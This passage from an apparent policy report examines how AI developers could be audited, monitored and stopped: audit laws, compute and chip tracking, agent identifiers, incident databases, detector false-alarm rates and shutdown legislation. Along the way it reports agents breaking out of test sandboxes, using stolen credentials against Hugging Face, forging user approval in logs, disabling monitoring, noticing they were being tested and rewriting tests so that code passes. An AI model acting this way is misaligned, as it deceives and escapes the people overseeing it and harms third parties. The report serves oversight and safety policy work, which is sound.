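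The researchers also admit that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were affected by the worry that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, though they stand by their conclusions. Investigators who needed no invitation would not have had that worry. The report was also posted on the forum LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*. A commenter there wants companies to give outside investigators the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. The board can subpoena records, and it writes its reports alone, although manufacturers' engineers help with the facts.

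METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, and would reserve deep investigations for the worst incidents.

| | Who pays | What outsiders may see | Who controls publication | If they disagree with the company |
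|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois auditor | The developer | What the audit reasonably needs, under the developer's security rules | The developer, which must publish a redacted report | The report records it, and the attorney general can sue |
| UK institute | Taxpayers | What the company agrees to share | The institute, within its agreements | It can publish its results or warn ministers |
| METR working with companies | Mostly donors | The models and systems the company opens | METR, after the company's redactions | It publishes its criticism |
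| July attack review | METR, with credits from OpenAI | Transcripts and messages from a set period | The researchers, after OpenAI's redactions | They can state that something important is missing |

### How audit laws have worked elsewhere

New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain automated tools to choose among candidates must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias by sex and race. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants that it uses the tool. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 students, searching as a job applicant would, found audits posted by 18 of 391 employers (4.6%) and notices posted by 13 (3.3%).

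An outsider cannot tell from these figures whether the other employers broke the law. The law applies only if the software substantially replaces human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own software does. An employer with no audit may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool does not count, or may be ignoring the law.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that New York City officials had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors who looked at the same companies found at least 17 possible cases. An AI audit law should therefore include a public list of the companies it covers. Illinois has provided for such a list, which will make a missing audit easy to notice.

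The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment with 473 of these plants. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was about 59%. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy.

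These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants they audited cut pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each change helped. Still, the usual system in Gujarat was similar to the one in Illinois, where the developer picks and pays its auditor. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of running the act. It could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself.

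### Standards and tests that auditors still lack

AI auditors often have neither a legal limit to check against nor an instrument to measure with, while the auditors in Gujarat had both. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants developed such standards over many decades, but nobody has an equivalent for judging whether an AI company's safeguards are adequate.

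Under the FRONTIER Act, a company's safeguards are adequate if the expected benefits of its model outweigh the catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This test depends on a probability nobody can estimate reliably. One verifier might put the yearly chance of a $10 trillion loss at 0.01% and another at 1%. The expected loss would be $1 billion a year for the first and $100 billion for the second, so they could honestly reach opposite verdicts on the same model, and the company would have an incentive to hire the first. Until better standards exist, auditors will do more good by checking specific facts, such as whether test systems share passwords.

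Tests of a model's behaviour are also less reliable if the model can detect that it is being tested. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that about 13% of transcripts from one set of automated tests contained remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 about being tested. An auditor should therefore compare test results with records of the model's ordinary work inside the company.

### Telling a real audit from a formal one

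What an audit finds depends heavily on who chooses the records. Suppose a company logged 10,000 security alerts in a year and mishandled 100 of them. An auditor who picks 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one mishandled alert. If the company picks the 300, the auditor may find none, however carefully she reads them. A report on a genuine audit will describe how the auditor drew the sample and list the people and systems she asked for but did not get.

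A regulator can also check auditors' work by repeating a small part of each audit, as the researchers did in Gujarat, or by comparing the findings with incidents that victims and employees reported. If an auditor approved a company's network security in March and agents had been using a forbidden route to the internet since January, the regulator should ask to see what the auditor tested. A clean report alone is no cause for suspicion, but the audits are not working if every developer receives one for several years while outsiders keep discovering escaped agents.

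Audit findings should change what the company does. A useful report sets a deadline for fixing each fault and names the manager responsible, and the next year's auditor tests whether the repair worked. If the same fault appears three years in a row, the company is treating the audit as just another expense. The regulator should also track which auditors lose their contracts. If companies regularly replace auditors who report problems, someone else should choose the auditor.

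## Watching computing power, agents and public evidence from outside

Auditors and evaluators can check a company's claims only if the company lets them in, and it often decides which records they see. But firms that rent out computers, chip makers, owners of websites that agents visit, and customers who post screenshots when something goes wrong also have evidence of what the company does. A monitor can use this evidence to test the company's claims without asking the company, though this evidence is usually less detailed than the company's own records.

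### Registers of training runs and cloud bills

A register of large training runs is a government list of who plans to train a model, how large the run will be, and where and when it will happen. Belfield notes that, until recently, governments learned of a new frontier model when its developer announced it or chose to tell them earlier. He suggests that a duty to notify the government could develop into a duty to argue in writing that a run is acceptably safe, as the builders of nuclear power plants must, and perhaps later into a requirement to get approval before training.

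A register contains only what developers declare, so officials need something to compare it with. Large training runs need many chips for a long time, and other companies can count both the chips and the time. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best. If it achieves 40% of that, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. A cloud provider, which rents computers to other companies, can calculate this from its own billing records without opening a customer's files.

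In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do, and report any that train large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Identity checks make it harder to rent chips under a false name, but they work less well against a customer who splits a job among several providers. If a developer rents 20,000 chips from each of five providers for those 29 days, each provider sees 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of California's threshold. Somebody would have to combine the five reports and notice that five differently named customers had the same owner.

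Bills also don't show what the chips were used for. Running a model to answer millions of users' questions can cost the same as training one. Some of the largest developers own their data centres, so they have no outside provider to report them. Others rent from companies that have invested in them, as Microsoft has in OpenAI and Amazon has in Anthropic, and those companies may be reluctant to report them.

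These methods would not have helped prevent the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was entitled to the computers it was using, and even a perfect register would have listed the research model as another declared run. Monitoring computation is useful for finding projects that a government does not know about, but it reveals little about how known projects behave.

### Chips that report on themselves

Chips could also be designed to let others check their location. Each chip would hold a secret digital key, and a trusted server would send it a request that can be answered correctly only with that key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request being sent, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away but cannot make it seem nearer. The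 Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed that advanced chips must have a way to verify their location before they can be exported, mainly to catch smuggling.

Location checks can show that a chip sold to Malaysia is no longer near Malaysia, but not what it is computing. Belfield describes a proposal for detecting undeclared training runs, in which an auditor sends challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre and sets a deadline for their answers. A chip that misses the deadline may be busy with such a run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing, which protects customers and trade secrets.

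The method's weakness is that a chip usually seems busy for an innocent reason, such as serving customers or being broken. The auditor would have to compare many missed deadlines with the operator's declared workload, and then visit the site. Belfield also expects inspectors to check for tampering, because an owner who extracted a chip's key could answer from anywhere. Chips sold before such a rule might also lack the hardware needed for secure reporting.

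### Identifiers and records for agents

A website owner usually can't tell whether a visitor is an AI agent, or whose agent it is. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers and activity logs for agents. The company running an agent could, for example, identify it by signing each request with a secret key. The website would check the signature against a published key to learn which company is responsible and which run of the agent to ask about. The company would keep a log of what the agent did in that run.

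In the Medicare case, signed requests could have cut much of the 83 days before the Australian government learned of the break-in. Staff at Services Australia could have identified OpenAI from the portal's own records, if they had looked at them.

An agent that has escaped its limits is unlikely to sign its requests, however. In July the agents used stolen credentials and left through a server that OpenAI had not intended as a route to the internet. Equipment that the agent does not control therefore has to add the identifier at every point where traffic leaves the company's network, because an agent could send unidentified traffic through any exit the company missed. Websites could refuse sensitive requests that carry no signature, but human visitors would then have to prove that they were human and give up some privacy to do so.

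Logs have a similar problem if an agent can write to them. *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家 on incidents collected in Britain, describes an agent that inserted a fake message from its user to simulate consent. Another agent made up an instruction to delete a directory of source code, imitating its user's writing style. A record of who approved an action is useful evidence only if the approval reached the log without passing through the agent.

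### The Loss of Control Observatory

Those incidents came from the Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, set up in February 2026 with money from the UK AI Security Institute. Its staff look for conversations with AI systems that users have posted publicly. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X, formerly Twitter, for evidence of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They also counted related behaviour, such as an agent openly defying an instruction.

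They began with posts that mentioned AI, used words suggesting deception or shock, and included an image or a link to a shared conversation. They told a cheap language model to remove only the obviously irrelevant posts. A stronger model then scored the rest from 0 to 9, with instructions to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. Finally, the researchers merged reports of the same event.

| Stage, 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 | Number left |
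|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 183,420 |
| Reports that scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

About three-quarters of the incidents (516) scored 5, the lowest passing mark, which the scorer could give when the evidence was partial or the behaviour fairly minor. Only one scored 8 and none scored 9. In the highest-scoring incident, an agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him by name. Its owner later released its instructions, which contained no request to do anything like this.

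The Observatory does not know whether every report is true. A shared link to a conversation is hard to fake, but a screenshot is easy to edit, and the researchers did not contact everyone who posted one. They tested the model's scoring on 52 posts that two experts had also scored, and the model agreed with the experts' joint verdict slightly better than the experts had agreed with each other. That is encouraging, but the sample was small and the researchers chose the posts themselves. They compare their data to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report suspected side effects of medicines, because individual reports may be wrong but a sudden cluster is worth investigating.

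Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 over the period, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, so more online discussion cannot easily explain the growth. Increased use might explain it, since many more people were running agents in March than in October. Without a count of agent runs, nobody can say whether each run had become riskier.

Later figures need the same caution. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, reports that the July count was nearly double June's. According to IT之家, the Observatory found 158 incidents in June and 306 in July, for a total of 1,664 by 9 August. But 306 is slightly fewer than the 319 in the month to 12 March, so most of July's rise was a return to earlier levels after a quiet June. The record came in the 30 days to 7 August, which averaged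 11.3 incidents a day, compared with a previous peak of 10.5 in March. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack during those 30 days, and the disclosure may also have prompted people to post.

Databases that rely on news reports find far fewer incidents of this sort. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the AI Incident Database, which covers all kinds of harm from AI, added 148 entries from May to July. The Observatory found 464 incidents in June and July alone. A deleted folder rarely makes the news, but its owner may well complain online. The Observatory still misses incidents that happen to people who don't use X, that companies keep quiet, or that the agent's user never notices.

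### Twelve traces and an untested method

Public posts are only one source of evidence. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) asked whether methods for tracking hackers and arms smugglers could detect an AI system outside human control. These methods include open-source intelligence, the practice of drawing conclusions from information that anyone can lawfully obtain. The researchers interviewed 14 experts, from cybersecurity staff to human rights investigators, and published a list of 12 observable traces in June. The table gives six of the traces with their ratings.

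| Trace | How feasible it is to observe | Value for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations posted by users | High | High |
| Work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task needs | High | High |
| Traffic to the companies that run frontier models | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide what a system is doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections or copies of a system | Low, but high with regulatory access | High |
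| Activity that never pauses as a person would | Medium | Low |

Bollinger and colleagues prioritize three methods. The first is the Observatory's collection of conversations. The second is searching public records of internet addresses and security certificates for signs that an AI system has set up connections or copied itself to new servers. In the third, analysts compare a system's reports to its operators with its actions, to find cases where it hides the extent of its work.

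They also recommend watching the traffic between agents and the few cloud companies that run frontier models. An agent needs a model for each step of its reasoning, so if the model is too large to run elsewhere, the agent has to keep contacting one of those companies. They call this the most reliable detection point now available and say that it needs no privileged access. That is hard to reconcile with their own table of methods, where they note that most of the relevant network data is not public. An outside group could not watch this traffic unless the providers helped or a law required them to. The method would also miss agents that run on their developer's own machines, as OpenAI's did in July, until those agents contacted someone outside.

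The researchers admit nobody has validated their methods against real incidents. Their ratings of behavioural signs rest on the views of only three experts. Tommy Shaffer Shane, an adviser to the study, also co-wrote the Observatory's paper, so the study's high ranking of his method is not an independent endorsement. One expert warned that a sufficiently advanced AI could blend into normal activity. Another warned that its aims might be so strange that nobody would think to look for their effects.

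The attack on Hugging Face began 18 days after the paper's date and is a partial test of the experts' advice to look for a mismatch between effort and aim. Hundreds of agents had broken into a company to help with a test score, which is such a mismatch. But an outsider could have seen the effort without knowing the aim. Even Hugging Face, with its own server records, could not at first tell who was responsible, and a group with only public data would probably have done worse.

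Outsiders can still assess an incident once its details are public. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks, in which analysts choose warning signs in advance and track them. The organization's staff used published accounts to place the summer's incidents at Level 2 on its scale of 0 to 5. They reached that grade independently, but most of the facts came from the companies and the UK institute.

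Bollinger and colleagues want an international monitor independent of AI developers and of any single country. It would link national groups, collect public evidence, and work with government AI institutes to obtain non-public data. They argue that companies and governments may have too little reason to watch every company's models and share what they find. Charitable foundations could pay for a small version now, without waiting for a treaty. The monitor could publish an embarrassing finding without losing a contract, but it would have no power to demand records, and X could end its access to posts. Its most useful early work might be testing the 12 traces on agents that a company had deliberately released in a closed network.

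### Ten real cases among ten thousand alarms

Any monitor that watches a large number of agents will have trouble with false alarms. Suppose agents complete a million runs a day, 10 of which are serious cases, and a detector catches 95% of serious cases but wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs. Each day it will catch nine or ten serious cases and raise about 10,000 false alarms (1% of the other 999,990 runs), so only about one alarm in 1,050 will be real.

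| Harmless runs wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,050 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.001% | 10 | about half |

The detector seems accurate, but serious cases are so rare that the harmless runs it flags by mistake far outnumber them. The same effect appears in real data from the Observatory. Of the 183,420 posts that passed its first screening, 895 were credible reports, or about one in 205.

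If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each alarm, 10,000 alarms a day would take about 1,670 hours to review, which is enough work for roughly 290 people on eight-hour shifts, five days a week. Nearly everything they read would be harmless, so their attention would probably fade, as it did for Anthropic's testers. A legislature that required this kind of monitoring but paid for only 20 reviewers would get a long queue of alarms, with the real cases mixed in among the false ones.

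If a second detector with the same accuracy rechecked the alarms, about 100 false alarms and nine real cases would remain, and three people could review them in a day. This works only if the two detectors make different mistakes. Two language models reading the same transcript could easily be fooled by the same lie, so the second check should use different evidence, such as network records. Watching fewer runs also helps. If only 20,000 runs a day ask for access to a new outside system, and all the serious cases are among them, the original detector would raise about 200 false alarms.

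Automatic pauses also have to allow for this many false alarms. If every alarm stopped the whole model, the first false alarm would shut it down within about nine seconds each day. Pausing only the run that raised the alarm would be much less disruptive, especially if the agent can resume after a quick check, but it would still interrupt 10,000 harmless jobs a day, some of them urgent. Blocking only the risky action, such as using a newly found password, while the rest of the job continues would do less damage. Stopping every copy of a model should require stronger evidence, such as several confirmed cases with the same cause.

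The detector in this example also misses one serious case every two days on average, and it could miss more if an agent tried to avoid detection. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public catalogue, includes 25 incidents in which an agent both exceeded its task and was deceptive in some way. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 25, because the agents did not effectively disable monitoring or erase the evidence. But a catalogue of discovered incidents leaves out any agent that successfully concealed its actions, and OpenAI has since reported agents that disabled monitoring and suppressed alerts. Verma argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) that detection has not kept pace with what AI systems can do, although companies tightened their security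 after the summer.

### How states could check one another's promises

A government that limits its own developers will want to know that rival governments are limiting theirs. The usual model for checking this is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. A state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors weigh and sample it, seal containers and install cameras. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had extracted plutonium only once, but the agency's samples indicated that it had done so several times.

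Belfield proposes a similar agency for AI. It would start with shared testing by national AI institutes and later move to trial inspections of data centres. A chip agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would support it. Each advanced chip would have an identity number in a registry, and inspectors would check random samples. States could import the chips only if the agency had certified their AI rules. Like the IAEA, the agency would also promote access to the technology to give countries a reason to join.

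The nuclear analogy works best for hardware. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each type of controlled nuclear equipment, whereas many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies. Large data centres are also hard to hide. He estimates that the biggest training run feasible by 2030 would need five gigawatts, as much electricity as a city of a million people. An inspector could compare chip makers' sales records with the chips in a data centre and its power supply.

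Nuclear-style monitoring works much less well for AI models. Plutonium has to be made and moved, but anyone with a copy of a model can duplicate it in hours and carry it away on a drive. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that figure has stayed useful for decades, whereas the computation needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less attractive if training became far more efficient or if developers could spread it across many sites. Inspectors can also miss secret facilities. After the 1991 Gulf War, they found that Iraq had run a hidden weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites.

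Another difficulty is that the treaty does not require the five nuclear powers it recognises to accept the same full inspections as other members. A similar exception in an AI treaty would exempt the United States and China, whose developers matter most, from full inspections. China also makes its own AI chips, so the threat of an import ban is weaker against it than against most countries.

Arms control between rivals may be a better model. The New START treaty let the United States and Russia each inspect the other's nuclear forces 18 times a year. Each side accepted inspections because it gained the same right. But the arrangement was fragile. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026. An AI version could begin with claims that inspectors can check without examining a model, such as the number of chips at a site. A promise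 to keep agents under control would be much harder to verify, because the evidence is in logs that neither country would want to show the other.

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk. In September 2026, after a summit between their presidents, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios. China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Because each government chooses what to report, the channel verifies nothing, but it could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If the July agents had broken into a Chinese company, officials in Beijing might have taken the attack for an American operation. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar danger from nuclear accidents. In 1971, 16 years before they accepted inspections of each other's missile bases, they agreed to warn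 each other at once of any unexplained incident that might lead to a detonation.

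## Giving someone the power to stop a system

A warning from a hotline between governments, a critical audit or a detector prevents harm only if someone who receives it can stop the system and is expected to. On 27 June 2026, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's responders traced an alert to the right test run, but the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. California could not have overruled them even if it had known. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the state's SB 53 lacks an emergency response, so officials who learned that a catastrophe was about to happen would have no special authority to prevent it.

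### Detect, challenge, stop and reverse

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that an AI system is under control only if some person can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, stop the system and reverse the result. That person must also stand to lose something by failing to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish this from technical control, which is whether anyone could stop the system at all. A company can have a working off switch but nobody with the authority, time or courage to use it.

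OpenAI's conduct last summer passes only part of the test. Its tools detected the problem in June. Staff could have challenged the advice to carry on, but nobody outside the company could. OpenAI stopped its agents in July, although it took nine days to find them all. It did not fully reverse what the agents had done, because they had already copied confidential files and left behind keys that let other agents take over the package server again.

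To show that it has control, a company would have to publish the name of the person who decides, the date the arrangement began, a number that outsiders can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested. An untested stop is "a claim, not a fact". For the number, Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer a count of the decisions that changed after someone challenged them. They don't want a count of stops, since frequent stops can mean either alert supervision or careless work earlier on.

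Rosenbacke and colleagues would also have each company sign a contract that lets an outside supervisor halt training runs above a set amount of computation, releases of models above a set level of ability, and the use of agents outside a sandbox. A pooled fund would pay the supervisor, who would not report to the chief executive. The proposal is modelled on bank supervision, in which officials first ask questions, then issue warnings, then give orders. Such powers are not enough on their own. The Swiss regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. The case for the proposal rests mostly on comparisons of this kind, and Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that no theory shows their measures will work.

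### Choices in the design

The hardest choice is what should allow officials to stop a system. Serious harm is easy to prove, but waiting for it means acting late. Officials who may act on a danger can step in earlier, but they may be wrong about it. Some events fall in between, such as an agent disabling its monitoring, which is a recorded fact even when nobody has been hurt.

The standard of proof should depend on how much the order costs. Suppose officials fear that agents will cause $10 billion of damage. Shutting down the whole service for a day would cost customers $300 million, while cutting off the agents from outside networks would cost $10 million. Assuming either measure would prevent the damage, the shutdown is worthwhile only if the chance of damage is above 3%, while cutting off the agents is worthwhile if it is above 0.1%. A law could let officials order a narrow, short restriction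 on modest evidence and require much stronger evidence for a full shutdown.

An order to stop a system also has to specify what to stop. Closing ChatGPT to the public in July would not have stopped any of the attacking agents, because they were running in an internal test. Stopping a training run leaves finished copies of the model in use, and shutting down the developer's copies doesn't affect copies held by others.

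The power to stop a system has to belong to someone who can use it quickly. The July agents needed less than 13 hours to take over several of Hugging Face's systems, so an order that waited for a two-day hearing would have come too late. An engineer on duty can act within minutes, and should be able to pause a run without asking permission. On a Toyota production line, any worker can pull a cord that stops the factory, and nobody may punish the worker for it. The state is slower, so it makes more sense as a backup for when the company refuses to act. Its emergency order has to take effect before the company can argue against it, so a review has to follow within days.

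Finally, someone has to decide when the system may run again. Before it does, the developer should have to repair the fault that led to the stop order, and an outsider should have to repeat the test that revealed the fault. If the developer had to prove the model safe in every respect, the system could never run again.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026 the Democrat Ted Lieu of California and the Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would cover companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from a system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. They would have to maintain the ability to stop the system from answering, cut off users and shut it down. Supporters quoted by Rep. Lieu's office point out that no law currently guarantees that a company can do this.

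The secretary of homeland security could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred, such as sabotage of a shutdown instruction, concealment from monitoring, or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The bill sets no standard of proof, but the order must be proportionate. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would carry out the order itself because the government would get no direct access to its servers. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking the secretary would not suspend the order. Disobeying it could cost the company $20 million a day.

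The trigger is both too narrow and too broad. It excludes anything that happens during "structured testing", so OpenAI could have argued that the attack on Hugging Face did not count. The government could reply that the test ended when the agents left the sandbox, but it would have to argue this during an emergency. Under the bill, loss of control also includes a system pursuing any goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A coding agent that rewrites a customer's tests so that its program passes would fit this definition. Only the proportionality requirement would then prevent an excessive order.

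The actions listed in the bill concern access and answering requests, not training. The list is not exhaustive, so an official might try to stop a training run anyway, and a court would have to decide whether the bill allowed it. The bill also has no rule on when an order ends.

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) calls the bill a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. That is doubtful, because the draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI told the public about its part in the attack. The article's stronger objection comes from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who warns of "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's standard and stop there. Testing the switch under realistic conditions would reduce this danger, but the bill does not explicitly require this. The bill will lapse unless Congress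 passes it before the new members meet in January 2027.

### California's shutdown orders and its cap on AI research

California's recommendations of 18 November 2026 would let the state act before an incident. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials could halt a model on "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. A bill would have to define "compelling evidence", which is not one of the usual American standards of proof. The state would step in only if the company had failed or refused to act. The order would take effect at once, though a court could suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and publish new guidance based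 on what it learned.

The plan would also require more of companies than the federal bill would. Companies would prepare, together with their cloud providers, to stop training runs and disable agents as well as restrict access, according to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* ("California moves to take the AI off switch from companies") in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, adds that independent evaluators would check these preparations and that companies would have to test how a shutdown might fail, for instance because the model resists or copies itself elsewhere, or because an intruder reaches the controls.

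The most unusual recommendation concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. Companies would report every quarter what share of their computing power goes to AI systems doing AI research, and the Governor of California wants the state to have the power to cap that share. If a company used 40,000 of its 100,000 chips this way, a 25% cap would make it move 15,000 of them to other work.

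A cap on automated research would slow the development of new models, which matters because checking them takes time. If a company finishes a new model every two months and one team needs three months to review each, then after a year the company will have built six models and the team will have reviewed three. But a company could easily relabel research as something else, because an agent that speeds up a customer's software may also speed up the company's own training software. And if companies reported only quarterly, officials could be unaware for up to three months that one had exceeded its cap.

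None of the recommendations is law. They revive an idea that Newsom vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*), and legislators could introduce bills from 7 December. By default, a law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure would take effect when signed but needs two-thirds of both houses. A law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority but would take effect about three months after the session ends. Wiblin notes that Governor-elect Becerra praised the shutdown power and several other parts of the plan but did not mention the cap.

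### What the European Commission can order

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can already require the provider of a general-purpose model on the market to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider that refuses.

The European Commission's power to withdraw an AI model from the market suits a slow investigation better than an emergency. The Commission may start with a dialogue, and if the company offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. It must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before acting, but it can act sooner in urgent cases. A withdrawal also applies to the EU market, so it may not reach a research model in an American data centre.

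| | Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Bill before the House | Advice to the legislature | Law, with fines since August |
| When officials can act | After a covered incident outside testing | On an imminent catastrophic threat or serious risk of loss of control, if the company does not act | When a measure is necessary and appropriate |
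| What they can stop | Answers and access, with training unclear | Training, agents and access | Supply in the EU |
| How the order ends | No rule | Officials lift it when the imminent danger has passed | No fixed procedure |

### The voluntary pauses of 2026

So far, companies have done most of the stopping themselves. The table lists pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced. They mostly affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts.

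| Pause | What came before it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet stricter controls (7 August) | OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in its own safety framework | Not stated |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning for models meant for release (announced 18 August) | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks, while its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August |
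| Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations and riskier training exercises (disclosed 31 August) | Its models had breached real organisations during tests | Several weeks |
| OpenAI: other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models (late September) | An agent in training got past a network filter on 20 September | No end date when announced |

The causes are not always clear. The Associated Press tied the September pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites, while OpenAI's report attributed it to the filter. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, which leaves the decision with OpenAI. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

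These pauses are evidence that companies can stop work despite competition. But no outsider had a legal right to check that the paused work had stopped, and a cloud provider's bills would not have shown whether it had. Only the 7 August pause followed a threshold the company had set in advance, and the others came after something had gone wrong.

Companies can also withdraw a promise to stop. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change did not prevent the pause on particular activities that summer, but it does mean that nobody can count on a longer pause, which would cost the company more. As Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, a company can slow its own work but not that of other companies. A legal power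 to stop several companies at once would partly solve this problem, at least within one country.

### How a stop power fails

An untested switch may not stop everything it should, as OpenAI found when one version of its research model kept running after the July halt. Customers can also lose track of their own agents. In a 2026 survey for a company that sells control tools, 82% of organisations found agents running that nobody had approved. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who treat the figure as rough, suggest giving every agent a named owner and an expiry date, so that it stops unless someone renews it. A regulator could test a developer's switch by choosing a model without notice, ordering a brief halt in a safe setting, and counting the copies still running an hour later.

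An order to stop a model can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. According to California's report, it is hard to disable models already running on independent servers. The Kill Switch Act covers companies that offer a system as a service, so it might not apply to a developer that only publishes weights. For open models, the last useful time to stop is before release. That makes a mistake in either direction more serious, although officials can reverse a ban but not a publication.

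A shutdown can also do harm. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the problem of businesses that depend on a model. A hospital can wait a day for a model that drafts letters, but it needs an immediate substitute for one that ranks emergency patients. Under the federal bill, officials would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to require a switch to a backup or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version is a poor substitute if it has the same fault. Hospitals and utilities should therefore practise working without the model, and officials should know before an emergency which customers to warn first.

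Whoever holds the power might also misuse it. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points out that the Trump administration would use the federal switch. A government could stop a company that had criticised it, or spare a dangerous one that it favoured. The federal government already intervenes without published criteria. In June 2026 it issued a directive to halt foreign use of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) presents this as further evidence that the country needs more stable regulation. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the administration also has a framework for AI models that amounts to licensing. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. A statute with narrow triggers and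 prompt court review would give officials less freedom to pick their targets than these arrangements do.

### Trading halts and triggers set in advance

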